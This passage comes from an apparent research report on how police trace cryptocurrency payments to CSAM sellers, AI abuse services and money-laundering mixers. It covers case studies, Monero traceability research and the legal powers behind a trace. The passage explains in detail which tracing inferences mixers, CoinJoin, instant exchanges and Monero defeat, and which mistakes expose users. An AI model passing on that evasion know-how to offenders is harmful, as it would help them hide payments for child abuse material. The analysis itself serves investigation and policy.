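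In 2025 a suspect in Brazil drew attention through his cash-out instead. TRM Labs' *Global Investigation Dismantles Dark Web CSAM Network Through Financial Tracing* describes a group of sites whose alleged administrator, a Peruvian living in Brazil, used several pseudonyms, mixers and intermediary accounts. TRM's analysts found that the sites shared wallets, that money had moved from older sites to newer ones, and that the administrator seemed to cash out at an exchange in Brazil. Brazilian police arrested him in September and found CSAM in his possession, and German police seized the servers.

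TRM, which sells tracing, presents its own data as necessary to the identification, but its account doesn't include the Brazilian or German police's view of that claim. Still, the case suggests that an operator who takes precautions on the blockchain can be exposed at the exchange where he converts his coins into money. Membership of some of the sites cost as little as $10.

Kidflix, which police closed in March 2025, was far bigger but offers less evidence about tracing. It had 1.8 million users between April 2022 and its closure. They bought tokens with cryptocurrency or earned them by uploading videos and by checking and sorting other people's. German and Dutch authorities seized the servers in an operation that involved more than 35 countries. OSCE credits this international police work and does not mention any tracing that led to the servers or the operators. Users who earned all their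 tokens would have left no payment to follow, so police would have to identify them from the site's records.

### Buyers who received nothing

On 20 March 2026, German authorities announced Operation Alice, an action against a network of fraudulent sites on Tor. *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* (Riehle, 2026) reports that one person ran more than 373,000 onion domains, which are website addresses that work only on Tor. More than 90,000 of them advertised CSAM. Customers registered with an email address and paid in bitcoin for packages that never arrived. Police seized 105 servers and identified 440 customers worldwide.

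The Complexity Science Hub, a research centre in Vienna, supplied the tracing methods (Complexity Science Hub, 2026). Its software, GraphSense, follows payments between addresses and looks for connections between seemingly unrelated cases. Bavarian prosecutors already suspected that the pages advertising CSAM were linked. Thomas Goger, the deputy head of their cybercrime office, said they realised only with the centre's methods that many other fraudulent offers, such as stolen financial and login details, belonged to the same operation.

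The centre has an interest in promoting its own methods, but Goger's account is fairly specific and comes from the prosecutors who used them. Tracing seems to have been most useful here for showing that thousands of apparently separate sellers were one business. It might do the same for nudification sites, many of which could share an owner. It is less clear how investigators got from the payments to a name. The authorities have issued an international arrest warrant for the suspect, a 35-year-old man in China.

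Neither Riehle nor the centre names the offence that police suspect the 440 customers of committing. The most likely one is attempting to obtain CSAM. German law punishes anyone who "undertakes" to obtain such material, which includes attempts, so a buyer can commit the offence even if the seller cheats him. The investigations into the customers are at an early stage, and being identified as a customer does not mean being charged.

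An attempt would be harder to prove than the offences at Welcome to Video, where the server recorded what each customer had downloaded. This network had nothing to download. Fewer than a quarter of its domains advertised CSAM, so a payment might have been for stolen passwords. Police would need to show which page a customer had paid through, perhaps from his registration email or the payment address on that page.

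The same question could arise with AI abuse services, since some of them also take money and deliver nothing, as researchers found when they paid WormGPT. Whether the customer of such a service has committed an offence would depend on what he tried to buy and whether the law where he lives covers attempts.

### Starting from the customer's exchange

Exchanges can look for sellers' customers themselves if they know which addresses belong to the sellers. OSCE reports that Coinbase compared the IWF's data with its own records and identified more than 6,500 people it believed were misusing its platform, though some of these cases may have innocent explanations. An exchange can start this kind of search without a seized server and while the seller is still in business.

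This kind of tracing can support a case against an individual alleged buyer. On 28 January 2026, California's attorney general announced the arrest of a high school teacher in Carlsbad on charges of possession and attempted possession of CSAM. According to the California Department of Justice, he had tried to buy such material online, which led to a search warrant and the seizure of his devices. TRM Labs' *Law Enforcement Using Blockchain Intelligence to Disrupt CSAM Networks* says that the investigation included tracing payments to and from known sellers. It does not report a conviction.

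TRM doesn't describe the steps of the Carlsbad trace, but it does describe how investigators traced payments in a separate case in Indianapolis, where police arrested another educator the same month on similar allegations. An exchange reported that a customer seemed to be buying CSAM, which generated a CyberTip, a report to the American clearing house for online child exploitation. Investigators got his name from the exchange's identity records, then followed his coins from the exchange through several intermediate addresses to one that TRM had labelled as a CSAM seller's. Screenshots and patterns in the seller's transactions supported the label.

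The intermediate addresses are the weakest part of a trace like this, because investigators have to show that either the customer or the seller's payment system controlled them. A search of the suspect's devices can settle this, but only after police have entered his home.

OSCE reports that bitcoin remains the main cryptocurrency for buying CSAM, although sellers increasingly convert their takings into Monero. Converting the bitcoin does not affect the records of the exchange that sent it, so police may be able to identify a seller's customers without ever identifying the seller.

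Police time is likely to be the limiting factor. TRM estimates that CSAM-related addresses received at least one cryptocurrency payment every two minutes over two years, or more than 500,000 payments in total. TRM has a commercial interest in a large figure, but even a tenth as many would be far more than investigators could follow up one by one.

In August 2026, Operation Lighthouse produced 29,120 addresses and other identifiers, 14,300 leads and over 7,700 flagged accounts. None of these is a count of suspects, and one person can have several accounts. After seizing the Welcome to Video server, police took 19 months to reach 337 arrests, even with the site's own records. If Operation Lighthouse moves at a similar pace, any arrests would mostly come in 2027 or 2028.

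## How far do mixers and instant exchanges limit tracing?

Many of Welcome to Video's customers paid the site directly from an exchange account, so investigators could get from a payment to a name in one step. Someone who expects this can first send the money through a mixer or an instant exchange, which swaps one coin for another, often with little or no identity check. The ledger still records every payment, but doesn't show which outgoing payment corresponds to which incoming one. To get further, investigators usually need the service's own records or a mistake by the person they are looking for.

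A mixer or instant exchange protects only the person who uses it. An operator who mixes his income doesn't hide the customers who paid him from exchange accounts, and a customer who mixes his coins before paying doesn't hide the operator's income.

### Which inference each kind breaks

A custodial mixer takes customers' coins into its own wallets and pays them back in different coins, minus a fee. Investigators normally assume that the coins leaving a suspect's address lead to him or to somebody he paid. But a mixer sends his coins to other customers and pays him with coins they deposited, so tracing either set leads to the wrong person.

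CoinJoin transactions defeat the co-spend heuristic and let people mix coins without handing them to anyone. Suppose five people each put in 0.1 bitcoin and each receive 0.1 bitcoin at a new address. The equal amounts make the transaction easy to recognise, so a careful analyst can leave it out of the clustering and avoid merging five strangers into one suspect. The analyst still can't tell which new address belongs to whom, but each participant who is later identified narrows the possibilities for the rest. If three of the five deposit their coins at exchanges that know their names, only two candidates remain for each of the other addresses.

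Tornado Cash is a pool run by a smart contract on Ethereum. People deposit standard amounts and can later withdraw to a new address by supplying a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits. Because the proof does not reveal which one and the amounts are all the same, neither can be used to trace a withdrawal to a particular deposit.

A trail may not continue on the same blockchain after funds reach an instant exchange. A customer might send the exchange bitcoin and receive USDT on Tron from its own reserves, with nothing on either blockchain to connect the two payments. An analyst can look for a USDT payment of about the right value at about the right time, but a busy blockchain may have many such payments.

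Bridges, which move coins between blockchains, are programs rather than businesses with private files. Liu, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions*, wrote software that reads the destination blockchain and the recipient's address for 20 bridges. To trace coins through an instant exchange that keeps its orders in a private database, investigators have to obtain the database. In *Two Russian Nationals Charged in Connection with Operating Billion Dollar Money Laundering Services*, the U.S. Justice Department announced the seizure of websites belonging to three illicit exchanges. Seizing a website's domain takes the service offline, but police need the servers to learn who its customers were.

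### Two test payments

In *Unmixing the mix*, Tippe and Deckers (2025) tried to trace their own money through two custodial mixers. They withdrew about 0.004 bitcoin from an exchange, sent it through the first mixer, and then sent part of the payout through the second. They loaded the Bitcoin blockchain into a database and searched for a path between each deposit and its payout. Neither mixer left a direct link during the mixing.

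The researchers did better when they assumed that an investigator knew something about the payment. For the first mixer, they searched the 24 hours after the deposit for payments equal to the deposit minus the exact fee, and found two, including the right one. When they used only the mixer's advertised range of fees, they found 4,453. An investigator who has made a test purchase may know an amount and a time, but is unlikely to know what fee somebody else paid.

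After about ten days, the second mixer pooled the researchers' deposit with coins from 94 other addresses. The money then moved through several more addresses to some that two commercial checking services attributed to an exchange. The exchange could identify the account holder, who might be the mixer's operator, but not the customer who received the payout. An investigator who followed this path to find the customer would therefore be asking about the wrong person.

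Mixing can also make coins look riskier. The two checking services scored the researchers' coins at 10% risk before the first mixer and about 30% afterwards. One service then blacklisted the address from which the researchers had paid the second mixer, and the other scored it at 26%. The researchers had bought their coins legally, so this is a small but clear example of a tool flagging people who had done nothing wrong.

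Two payments of a few hundred dollars or less can't show how often tracing through a mixer succeeds. A mixer can also change its methods, as the researchers point out, so a pattern police learn from test payments may not last.

### What BestMixer's traffic revealed

Dutch police shut down BestMixer in May 2019 after tapping its servers on and off since July 2018. Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues worked on police premises to analyse 173 days of the captured traffic for *Mixed Signals* (2023). Officers had first replaced the customers' IP addresses with codes, so the researchers could see when two orders came from the same address but not which address it was.

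The traffic included the deposit address, payout addresses, amount and time of each order, and usually the customer's IP address. BestMixer also gave customers a code to enter on later visits so that they would never get back coins they had previously deposited. The researchers used the codes to link each returning customer's orders.

Customers could download a signed "letter of guarantee" proving that the deposit address belonged to BestMixer. The letter listed both the deposit address and the payout addresses, revealing the link that customers were paying to hide. The researchers found copies in the traffic between BestMixer and its own database.

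They then checked the orders against the blockchain and kept 15,574 whose payments in and out had happened as recorded. For those orders, the wiretap linked the payments in to the payments out without any analysis of the mixer's methods. For orders placed before the tap began, police would depend on BestMixer's stored records, and the study doesn't establish how long BestMixer kept them.

Many customers did little to hide themselves. Of the 14,085 transactions with a recorded IP address, 5,479 (39%) came from what looked like a home or mobile connection. About three quarters of these were in ten countries, led by Germany and the United States, where police can demand a subscriber's name from an internet provider. Among returning customers, 52% exposed their own connection at least once, and 174 people hid it every time except one. Providers keep these records only for a limited time, so an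 IP address from an old server may no longer lead to a name.

The payouts offered a second way to identify people. Chainalysis had labelled the recipients of 39% of payouts, or 63% by value, and the researchers think customers mainly chose low-risk services such as exchanges. If police have the mixer's records, they can trace a suspect's deposit to the matching payout, and from there to an exchange that checked the suspect's identity.

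### Tornado Cash under sanctions

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 and removed it in March 2025. Liu and colleagues found that deposits over those 957 days were 71% lower than in an equivalent period before the sanctions, but still came to about $2 billion. The earlier period included the 2021 cryptocurrency boom, so the sanctions probably don't explain all of the fall.

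People with stolen money kept using Tornado Cash despite the sanctions. Attackers used it in 47 of the 60 Ethereum security incidents studied (78%). Most of these attackers were unlike the operator of a nudification site, who collects many small payments, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such operators use mixers. It does suggest that the sanctions mainly deterred users who had something to lose by breaking them.

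Sanctions also did not stop the program from running. Computers called block producers choose which transactions to add to Ethereum, and only 19% of blocks came from producers that enforced the sanctions. Even those producers refused only direct transactions with sanctioned addresses, and accepted the money once it had moved to other addresses.

The study also shows a problem with treating any contact with a mixer as suspicious. Within 48 hours of the sanctions, somebody had sent a total of 12 ether from sanctioned services to addresses that held more than 9 million ether. A rule that flagged every address with sanctioned money would have flagged all of them. Such a rule could also mislead an exchange or police force looking for an abuse service's customers.

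Liu and colleagues propose a score instead:

$$\varphi = \frac{I}{B}$$

Here *B* is an address's balance and *I* is the part of it that came from sanctioned addresses. An address with 10 ether, 1 of them from Tornado Cash, scores 0.1. If the 12 ether had all gone to one address holding 9 million, it would score about 0.000001, too low to give anyone reason to look at it.

Liu and colleagues tested their tracking method on the 2025 theft from Bybit, an exchange, using published lists of the thieves' addresses. The method found 74.1% of the listed addresses, and 97.6% of the addresses it flagged were on the lists. It follows money outward from known addresses but does not identify which depositor made a particular Tornado Cash withdrawal, though they cite other research that tries to reconstruct those links.

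Police can't seize a program that runs on thousands of computers, so prosecutors charged its developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges.

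Prosecutors brought a similar case against the founders of Samourai Wallet, an app that arranged CoinJoin transactions. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. In November 2025 a New York court sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four.

These convictions may discourage people from building such software, but they help much less with tracing, at least for Tornado Cash. The program never recorded which withdrawal matched which deposit, so its developers could not supply a customer list.

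### Seized mixers

Investigators made test transactions in the American cases against ChipMixer, Helix and Bitcoin Fog, but Tippe and Deckers found that these did not lead directly to any of the operators. The FBI's breakthrough with ChipMixer came when it found the IP address of one of the mixer's hidden servers, and the account behind that server led to the alleged operator.

German and Swiss authorities took down Cryptomixer in the last week of November 2025. According to Riehle's *"Cryptomixer" Taken Down* (2026), it had allegedly laundered more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin since 2016. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency mixing service used to launder money taken down* (2025) lists three servers, more than 12 terabytes of data and over €25 million in cryptocurrency among the items seized, but mentions no arrests.

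A notice on Cryptomixer's seized website, quoted in Help Net Security's *Cryptomixer crypto laundering service taken down by law enforcement*, warns that the service's users and operators are subject to investigation and prosecution. The seized data could contain logs that identify users. If those logs resemble BestMixer's traffic, police may be able to reconnect payments going back years. The notice is mostly a deterrent if Cryptomixer deleted its records.

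### AudiA6 and the borrowed names

AudiA6 advertised itself as a mixer but moved customers' money through accounts at ordinary exchanges. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) reports that the service is suspected of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, for commissions of 3% to 10%. The group had opened thousands of accounts with stolen or purchased identities, and investigators found more than 6,000 identity-check records linked to them.

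If police had asked an exchange about one of these accounts, it would have named somebody who had sold or lost his documents. But the exchange would also have had records of the money's movements. Undercover agents sent money through AudiA6 six times between December 2022 and May 2026, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly feds charge two with running a cryptocurrency money laundering scheme* (2026) quotes investigators as saying that the transactions "could be directly traced through exchange records". With those records, police could follow the money from a customer's deposit to his payout, which they could not have done from the public ledger alone.

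The names of the alleged operators seem to have come mainly from servers. Flare's *The Rise and Fall of AudiA6* (2026), a security company's summary of the US affidavit, describes a server in Iceland that backed up to storage in Germany. German records showed that one of the two men had rented the storage. The backups also held AudiA6's list of exchange log-ins, scanned passports and thousands of risk scores it had run on customers' coins. About half of the scores were above the limit AudiA6 promised for the coins it paid out.

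Police arrested the two men in Georgia on 10 June 2026, and US prosecutors said they would seek extradition. FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million 'AudiA6' crypto laundering pipeline* (2026), a US agency's copy of Europol's statement, adds that police had arrested a Ukrainian man in Poland in September 2025 and identified other people from his devices.

American investigators could tie little of the money directly to a crime. According to the IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026), AudiA6 had received about 10,333 bitcoin since 2021, worth $389.7 million when it arrived. Only 393 bitcoin, or 4%, came directly from known criminal sources. More came indirectly. Tracing tools also miss many criminal addresses, and some customers had probably moved their coins before sending them to the service. Prosecutors can also point to the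 service's advertisements and to what it told undercover agents, including the reply "don't care" when one asked in April 2026 whether stolen bitcoin was acceptable.

### Do customers making small payments use mixers?

BestMixer handled many small sums. Half of its transactions were under about $225, and the median for people who used it only once was $179, so its customers clearly weren't all ransomware gangs. A $10 pack of fake nudes would still be a very small order by comparison.

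The data do not record why people mixed their coins. Chainalysis's labels connected only 1.4% of deposits to high-risk sources such as darknet markets, but they covered only 12% of deposits, so this is weak evidence that few customers were laundering criminal income. Some customers may have been hiding a planned purchase, and others may simply have wanted privacy.

Many customers of Welcome to Video and Dark Scandals paid without mixing their coins first, even though they risked years in prison. But this evidence is biased because police found these customers by tracing their payments, so customers who successfully mixed their coins would be missing from it.

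Mixing fees are unlikely to deter anyone. BestMixer charged 0.5% to 3.5%, which is at most 35 cents on $10, before network fees. The effort of finding a mixer and the need to trust a stranger with the coins probably matter more. Someone who mainly wants to keep a nudification site off a shared bank statement already gets that by paying in cryptocurrency. Most customers of AI abuse services therefore probably don't use mixers, and police are more likely to lose track of them in a payment processor's records.

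Operators have more reason to mix than one-time buyers do, because their income collects in a few places and they face more serious charges. The alleged administrator of the CSAM sites in Brazil used mixers, for example. Operators can also afford to mix. AudiA6 kept about $300 of one undercover agent's $5,000 and $400 of another payment of about $5,100. At those rates, laundering WormGPT's takings of roughly $10,000 would have cost $600 to $800, much less than the share that many nudification services pay their affiliates.

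The payments an operator makes to run his service can still expose him, even if he mixes his income. According to Tippe and Deckers, investigators identified the man behind the mixer Bitcoin Fog by tracing the bitcoin that paid for its website.

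## How far do privacy coins limit tracing?

A privacy coin hides much more of its ledger than a mixer does, since a mixer hides only the link between two payments. The most important privacy coin is Monero, which launched in 2014 and had a market value of about $3 billion in November 2023.

An investigator who has only a service's Monero address can learn almost nothing from the blockchain. In a few cases, police have said they traced Monero payments, but they have not explained how, and other evidence seems to account for much of what they found.

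### What a Monero payment shows

When a customer pays a service in Monero, the address on the service's checkout page never appears on the blockchain. For each payment, the customer's wallet uses that address to generate a new one-time address and sends the coins there. Only the service can recognise that all these addresses belong to it. Lin and colleagues totalled WormGPT's takings by looking up two addresses, but looking up a Monero address would have shown no payments.

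The ledger also doesn't show how much Adam paid. Since 2017, Monero has used a system called RingCT, which hides the amounts but still lets the network check that a transaction creates no new money. So Carl, the police officer, can't look for payments that match the service's price list.

A ring signature hides which coin Adam spent. His wallet lists the real coin with 15 decoys, which are other people's coins chosen from the blockchain. The signature proves that he owns one of the 16 coins without revealing which one. Each payment also includes a "key image", a value unique to the spent coin, so that the network can reject a second attempt to spend it.

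Carl can still make a test purchase, and he will know which coin he sent. He will see that coin listed in several later transactions, mostly as a decoy. If the operator combines his earnings into one payment, each input has its own ring of 16 possible coins, so the co-spend heuristic has no clear set of addresses to join. The change heuristics also fail, because every output goes to a new address and the amounts are hidden.

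### Weaknesses in the early years

Monero was much easier to trace in its early years. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser, Soska and colleagues, 2017) found that 64% of all inputs in those years had no decoys, so anyone could see which coin the sender had spent, as on Bitcoin.

These payments also exposed people who did use decoys. If a ring lists three coins and two are known to have been spent elsewhere, the third must be the real one. The researchers identified the real coin with certainty in 63% of the inputs that had at least one decoy.

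The researchers also found that the software chose decoys that were too old. People tend to spend coins soon after receiving them, so the newest coin in a ring was usually the real one. This was true in 92% of the cases where the researchers knew which coin was real, and they estimated it was true for 80% of all inputs with decoys.

Monero's developers had already begun to fix these problems. From March 2016 the network required at least two decoys, and the share of inputs that could be deduced with certainty fell from 95% that month to 20% in January 2017. Later versions picked more recent coins as decoys, partly on the researchers' advice, and raised the minimum to four.

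By 2018 the known heuristics for tracing Monero had largely stopped working. *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (Hinteregger and Haslhofer, 2018) studied Monero alongside two currencies that had split off from it and shared its earlier history. Someone who spent the same coin on two of these blockchains could reveal which coin in a transaction was really being spent and which were decoys. This method traced only a small number of inputs. The paper then tested the heuristics against those inputs, and on recent transactions they did not do significantly better than random guessing.

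The fixes did not protect payments already made. Möser and colleagues estimated that the weaknesses might affect more than 200,000 transactions between July 2016 and February 2017. Those weaknesses could help in an old case against a customer of AlphaBay, which accepted Monero, but not in cases involving AI abuse services, which opened years later.

### What research since 2024 has found

*Monero Traceability Heuristics* (Hammad and Victor, 2024) examined newer weaknesses. Both researchers worked for TRM Labs, which sells tracing, so they had a commercial reason to find that Monero could be traced. The weakness most useful for tracing was a bug in widely used wallet software, which often made the real coin recognisable in payments made before April 2023. Using this bug, they identified almost 1.4 million spent coins. On a test network where they knew which coins were real, the method was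 wrong in two of 92,954 cases.

Developers fixed the bug in April 2023. Hammad and Victor then combined all their methods and calculated how many of the 16 coins in a typical ring could still be the one spent. In October 2023 the average was still above 14. A random guess would therefore be right about once in 14 tries, compared with once in 16 without these methods.

Hammad and Victor report a precision of 94.59% for one heuristic, which concerned people who mine Monero through a shared pool. That figure counts every coin the method labelled, including decoys. They could check 142 of the coins it had picked out as really spent, and all 142 identifications were wrong. An investigator needs to know which coin was really spent, so the 94.59% would be badly misleading in a warrant application. Hammad and Victor also warn that every heuristic can produce false positives.

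Statistical methods can do better than one in 14 because the software chooses decoys based on how people spent Monero in its first three years, and habits have changed since. By April 2025, the best known method had an estimated chance of about 1 in 4.2 of picking the real coin. This is a much more serious weakness, but a guess that is wrong about three times out of four is only a weak lead.

Guesses become less useful as the money moves. *On Defeating Graph Analysis of Anonymous Transactions* (2024) notes that the chance of correctly following a chain of transactions should fall exponentially with its length. If each guess succeeds with probability *p* and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all *n* right is:

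$$P = p^{n}$$

If an investigator has a 1 in 4.2 chance of following each payment correctly, they would follow two payments correctly about 6% of the time and three about 1% of the time. By contrast, Bitcoin investigators followed the Betcoin thief's coins for twenty steps.

Other researchers have looked for evidence outside the rings. In *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) watched network traffic to link payments on the live Monero and Tor networks to the computers that sent them. This method requires watching the traffic when a payment is made, so it could help with a suspect who is still active but not with past sales. *ART* (2025) looks for patterns of behaviour in Monero transactions linked to crime, and presents its work as an initial step.

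Seized devices are probably the most useful source of evidence. According to *Advanced Monero wallet forensics* (2025), examiners can recover secret keys and other information from a computer's memory and from the wallet's own files. The operator's wallet has to identify which payments belong to him. Police must first find him and seize his laptop, but they may then be able to read sales that nobody could see on the blockchain, much as they used the records on Ross Ulbricht's laptop.

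### The planned replacement for rings

Monero's developers plan to replace rings with full-chain membership proofs, which prove that the sender owns one of the coins on the blockchain without showing which one. According to *Full-Chain Membership Proofs Development* (Parker, 2024), this would increase the number of possible coins from 16 to 100 million. Investigators could then no longer use the ages of the coins in a ring to guess which one was spent.

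Monero had not activated its FCMP++ upgrade by 20 October 2026 and had no date for doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*. In April, j-berman (2026), in *FCMP++ Integration Audit*, asked Monero's supporters for 500 XMR (Monero's unit of currency), worth about $150,000, to pay for a three-stage security audit of the new code.

Payments made before the upgrade will still have 16-coin rings, so better statistical methods could make some of them easier to trace. Exchange records and seized laptops would be as useful after the upgrade as before it.

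### Two cases in which police followed Monero

In 2020, someone with stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a large Finnish psychotherapy provider, demanded bitcoin from the company and then from individual patients. Vumetric's *Vastaamo hacker traced via ‘untraceable’ Monero transactions, police says* (2024) reports that Finnish investigators followed the payments to Julius Kivimäki with help from Binance, a large exchange. He had allegedly converted the money to Monero and later back to bitcoin.

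The police published their conclusion but not their method. According to Protos' *Did law enforcement in Finland crack Monero's privacy technologies?*, they thought it "very likely" that the Monero had gone to Binance. That wording suggests a probabilistic inference rather than a break in Monero's cryptography. Binance would have known the amount and time of any deposit, which the blockchain hides. If these closely matched the money that went into Monero, the police could have justified "very likely" without a new way to trace ring signatures.

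Police probably came to suspect Kivimäki through evidence other than the Monero analysis, though that analysis may well have strengthened the case. The extortionist had accidentally published files from his own server along with the patient records, which gave investigators many leads. A Finnish court had ordered Kivimäki's detention in his absence by October 2022, more than a year before the police talked publicly about Monero. A court convicted him in April 2024.

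The Japanese case is even less clear. In October 2024, police arrested 18 people over a scheme that used stolen credit card details to make fake purchases on an online marketplace. Japanese press reports said that a national cybercrime unit had identified the alleged ringleader partly by analysing Monero transactions, apparently a first for Japan. The police did not disclose how they analysed the transactions. The marketplace and the card companies would have had their own records of the fake sales, so outsiders can't tell how much the Monero analysis contributed.

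Police have reason to keep quiet about a method of tracing Monero that works, but they would also benefit if criminals believed in one that didn't. TRM Labs' *The Rise of Monero* provides some evidence against a reliable method. It describes tracing Monero "with certainty" as difficult, even though the company would gain customers by claiming that it could trace Monero reliably.

### Who takes Monero, and from whom?

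Most use of Monero may be legal. Möser and colleagues estimated that illicit payments made up at most 25% of transactions, and noted that activists and people living under repressive governments also need privacy. Their estimate dates from 2017, when AlphaBay accounted for about a quarter of daily transactions at its peak. Researchers would struggle to repeat the calculation now that amounts are hidden.

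Some drug markets, such as Archetyp, have accepted only Monero, while sellers of CSAM still seem to take mainstream coins from customers and then launder the income through Monero, according to Chainalysis. Their customers should therefore be easier to trace than the sellers.

Chainalysis is badly placed to test this, however, because its tools rely on public ledgers, and a seller who takes Monero directly from customers would hardly appear in its data. Counting the payment methods that sellers advertise avoids this problem.

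In 2024 the IWF counted the payment options in 851 reports of CSAM where analysts could see how to pay, and OSCE reproduces the count. Analysts recorded 1,678 options, of which 1,067 were cryptocurrencies, spread over 518 reports. Bitcoin accounted for 386, so about three quarters of the reports that offered any cryptocurrency offered bitcoin, assuming that analysts counted each coin once per report. Litecoin, Ethereum and Dogecoin accounted for another 243.

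The table doesn't list Monero separately, so it must be among the 380 cryptocurrency options counted as "other". USDT, the most widely used stablecoin, must also be there if sellers accepted it. Monero therefore made up at most 36% of the cryptocurrency options, and probably much less. This supports the first half of Chainalysis's finding, that most sellers let customers pay in a traceable coin. The table doesn't show which coin customers chose when sellers accepted both Monero and a traceable coin.

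The evidence gives less support to the second half of the inference, that operators are harder to find. Police detained the Uzbek suspect without publicly identifying any customers, and hosting bills and cash-outs can expose an operator even if the money cannot be traced in between.

Changing bitcoin into Monero also leaves a last visible step, the payment to whoever supplies the Monero. The supplier is usually an exchange or an instant exchange, which may have recorded who sent the bitcoin and where the Monero went.

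The best guess is that customers of AI abuse services mostly pay in coins that police can trace, when they use cryptocurrency at all. A seller of $10 packs loses sales if buyers must first learn how to get Monero. However, there seems to be no published count of how many of these services accept Monero, and sellers of AI-generated CSAM have more reason to insist on it than nudification sites do.

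### Exchange delistings and the European rule

Monero has become harder to get because large exchanges have stopped trading it. Binance dropped it in February 2024, a few weeks after the Finnish police described Binance's help in the Vastaamo case. Kraken stopped trading it in the European Economic Area later that year. According to EconoTimes' *Four Monero Spot Pairs Face KuCoin Delisting on Nov. 30*, KuCoin scheduled Monero trading to end on 30 November 2026 and withdrawals to end on 31 December.

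From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will prohibit banks and regulated crypto businesses from keeping accounts that make transactions anonymous, including through "anonymity-enhancing coins". The rule applies to businesses that hold or move coins for customers, so people will still be able to keep Monero in their own wallets and pay each other with it.

Supporters of the rule argue that an exchange can't meet its legal duty to look for signs of criminal money when it handles a coin like this. It can check a bitcoin address against a tracing company's labels, but with Monero it sees an amount arrive and has to rely on the customer's explanation of where it came from. Closing the regulated exchanges to Monero also makes it harder to turn large amounts of the coin into ordinary money.

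Opponents say the rule treats a wish for privacy as evidence of crime. Paying a shop from an ordinary bitcoin wallet may show the shopkeeper the customer's balance and past payments, and Monero users can reasonably object to that. Opponents can also argue that delisting makes policing harder. If Kivimäki sent his Monero to Binance, the case against him benefited because a regulated exchange accepted it. After delisting, the same person would have to use a business that may keep no records or ignore police requests.

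The policing argument seems right for operators who are determined to hide their income. They will go wherever Monero still trades, just as thieves kept using Tornado Cash throughout the American sanctions. The rule probably helps the police a little with customers. Somebody who wants a fake nude immediately is unlikely to search for an unregulated exchange when the site also takes bitcoin, so more of these purchases should stay on ledgers that investigators can read. The rule will not affect customers who pay by card.

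## What laws and legal powers does a trace depend on?

A trace usually ends at a company, and police need a legal power to make that company hand over its records. Courts and prosecutors generally use these powers only to investigate a crime. An accurate trace can therefore fail to support enforcement, either because police cannot compel the company or because the customer broke no law by paying.

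### Asking an exchange for a name

American investigators can subpoena an exchange's records without a judge's prior approval. In the investigation that caught Richard Gratkowski, agents used tracing software to find the cluster of bitcoin addresses belonging to a site that sold CSAM. They then served a grand jury subpoena on Coinbase for information on every customer who had sent bitcoin to any of those addresses. Coinbase named Gratkowski among others, and the agents used this information to obtain a warrant to search his house, where they found a hard drive containing CSAM. He argued that the earlier steps had also required a warrant.

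The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in 2020. The Fourth Amendment protects information in which people have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they generally lose that expectation when they voluntarily give it to a business. The Supreme Court applied this "third-party doctrine" to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter* (2018), it declined to extend the doctrine to mobile phone location records, which reveal a great deal about a person's life and are created by everyone who has a phone, whether they want to or not.

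The appeals judges thought bitcoin payments were more like bank records. A ledger entry contains only an amount and two addresses, users know that the ledger is public, and few people need bitcoin for daily life. The judges also compared Coinbase to a bank, because the same federal law requires both to keep customer records. They added that they would have allowed the evidence even if the Supreme Court later protected such records, because the agents acted in good faith.

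Another federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Harper v. Werfel* (2024), a challenge to an IRS demand for records of more than 14,000 Coinbase customers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, so the American position looks fairly settled. In England, police normally need a judge to order an exchange to produce customer records. The judge can independently question how reliable the trace is, but may not do so if they see only the police's account.

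### When the exchange is abroad

Police who need records from another country can use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence for it. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer such requests. If an operator moved his income through exchanges in two foreign countries and police had to make the requests one after the other, they might wait 20 months at that pace. Anti-money-laundering laws typically make exchanges keep identity documents and payment records for at least five years, but records of who logged in from where may be deleted sooner.

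The process is faster within the EU. Under a European Investigation Order, the receiving country has 30 days to accept a request and another 90 to carry it out. Since August 2026, EU authorities have been able to order some online companies in other member states to produce data within ten days. These ten-day orders don't cover financial services, so they would probably help police get the operator's name from a hosting company, but not from an exchange.

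Many large exchanges answer foreign police directly, as Binance apparently did for the Finnish investigators in the Vastaamo case. This is much quicker than a formal request, but it depends on the exchange being willing. Formal requests are also limited because many countries will force a company to hand over evidence only if the conduct would be a crime under their own law too. That condition is easy to meet for CSAM and much harder for a fake nude of an adult.

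### The travel rule

The travel rule requires a crypto business that sends coins for a customer to give the sender's and recipient's names to the business receiving the coins. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this rule from bank transfers to cryptocurrency in 2019. The United States applies it to transfers of $3,000 or more. Since 30 December 2024, the EU has applied it to transfers of any size between crypto businesses.

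A customer's exchange may have to send his name with a $10 payment, depending on where the exchange is and how the service collects money. An American exchange would not have to send it. An EU exchange would have to send it to the service's payment processor if that processor were regulated, and police could then ask the processor for a list of customers instead of approaching each exchange separately. If the service collected payments in its own wallet, no business would receive the name.

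The rule is more useful against operators because they move larger sums. If an operator sends $10,000 from an account at one regulated exchange to an account at another, both exchanges should have his name.

### What operators can be guilty of

Selling AI-generated CSAM is the clearest case. Making, possessing or distributing it was already illegal in the UK before the latest legislation, according to *Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. US law covers images indistinguishable from photographs of real children and images altered to show an identifiable child. Prosecutors can also use obscenity law against other sexual images of children.

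The law on nudification services is newer and less uniform:

| Place | Operator | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Making or supplying the tool is a crime | Creating or requesting an image without consent is a crime |
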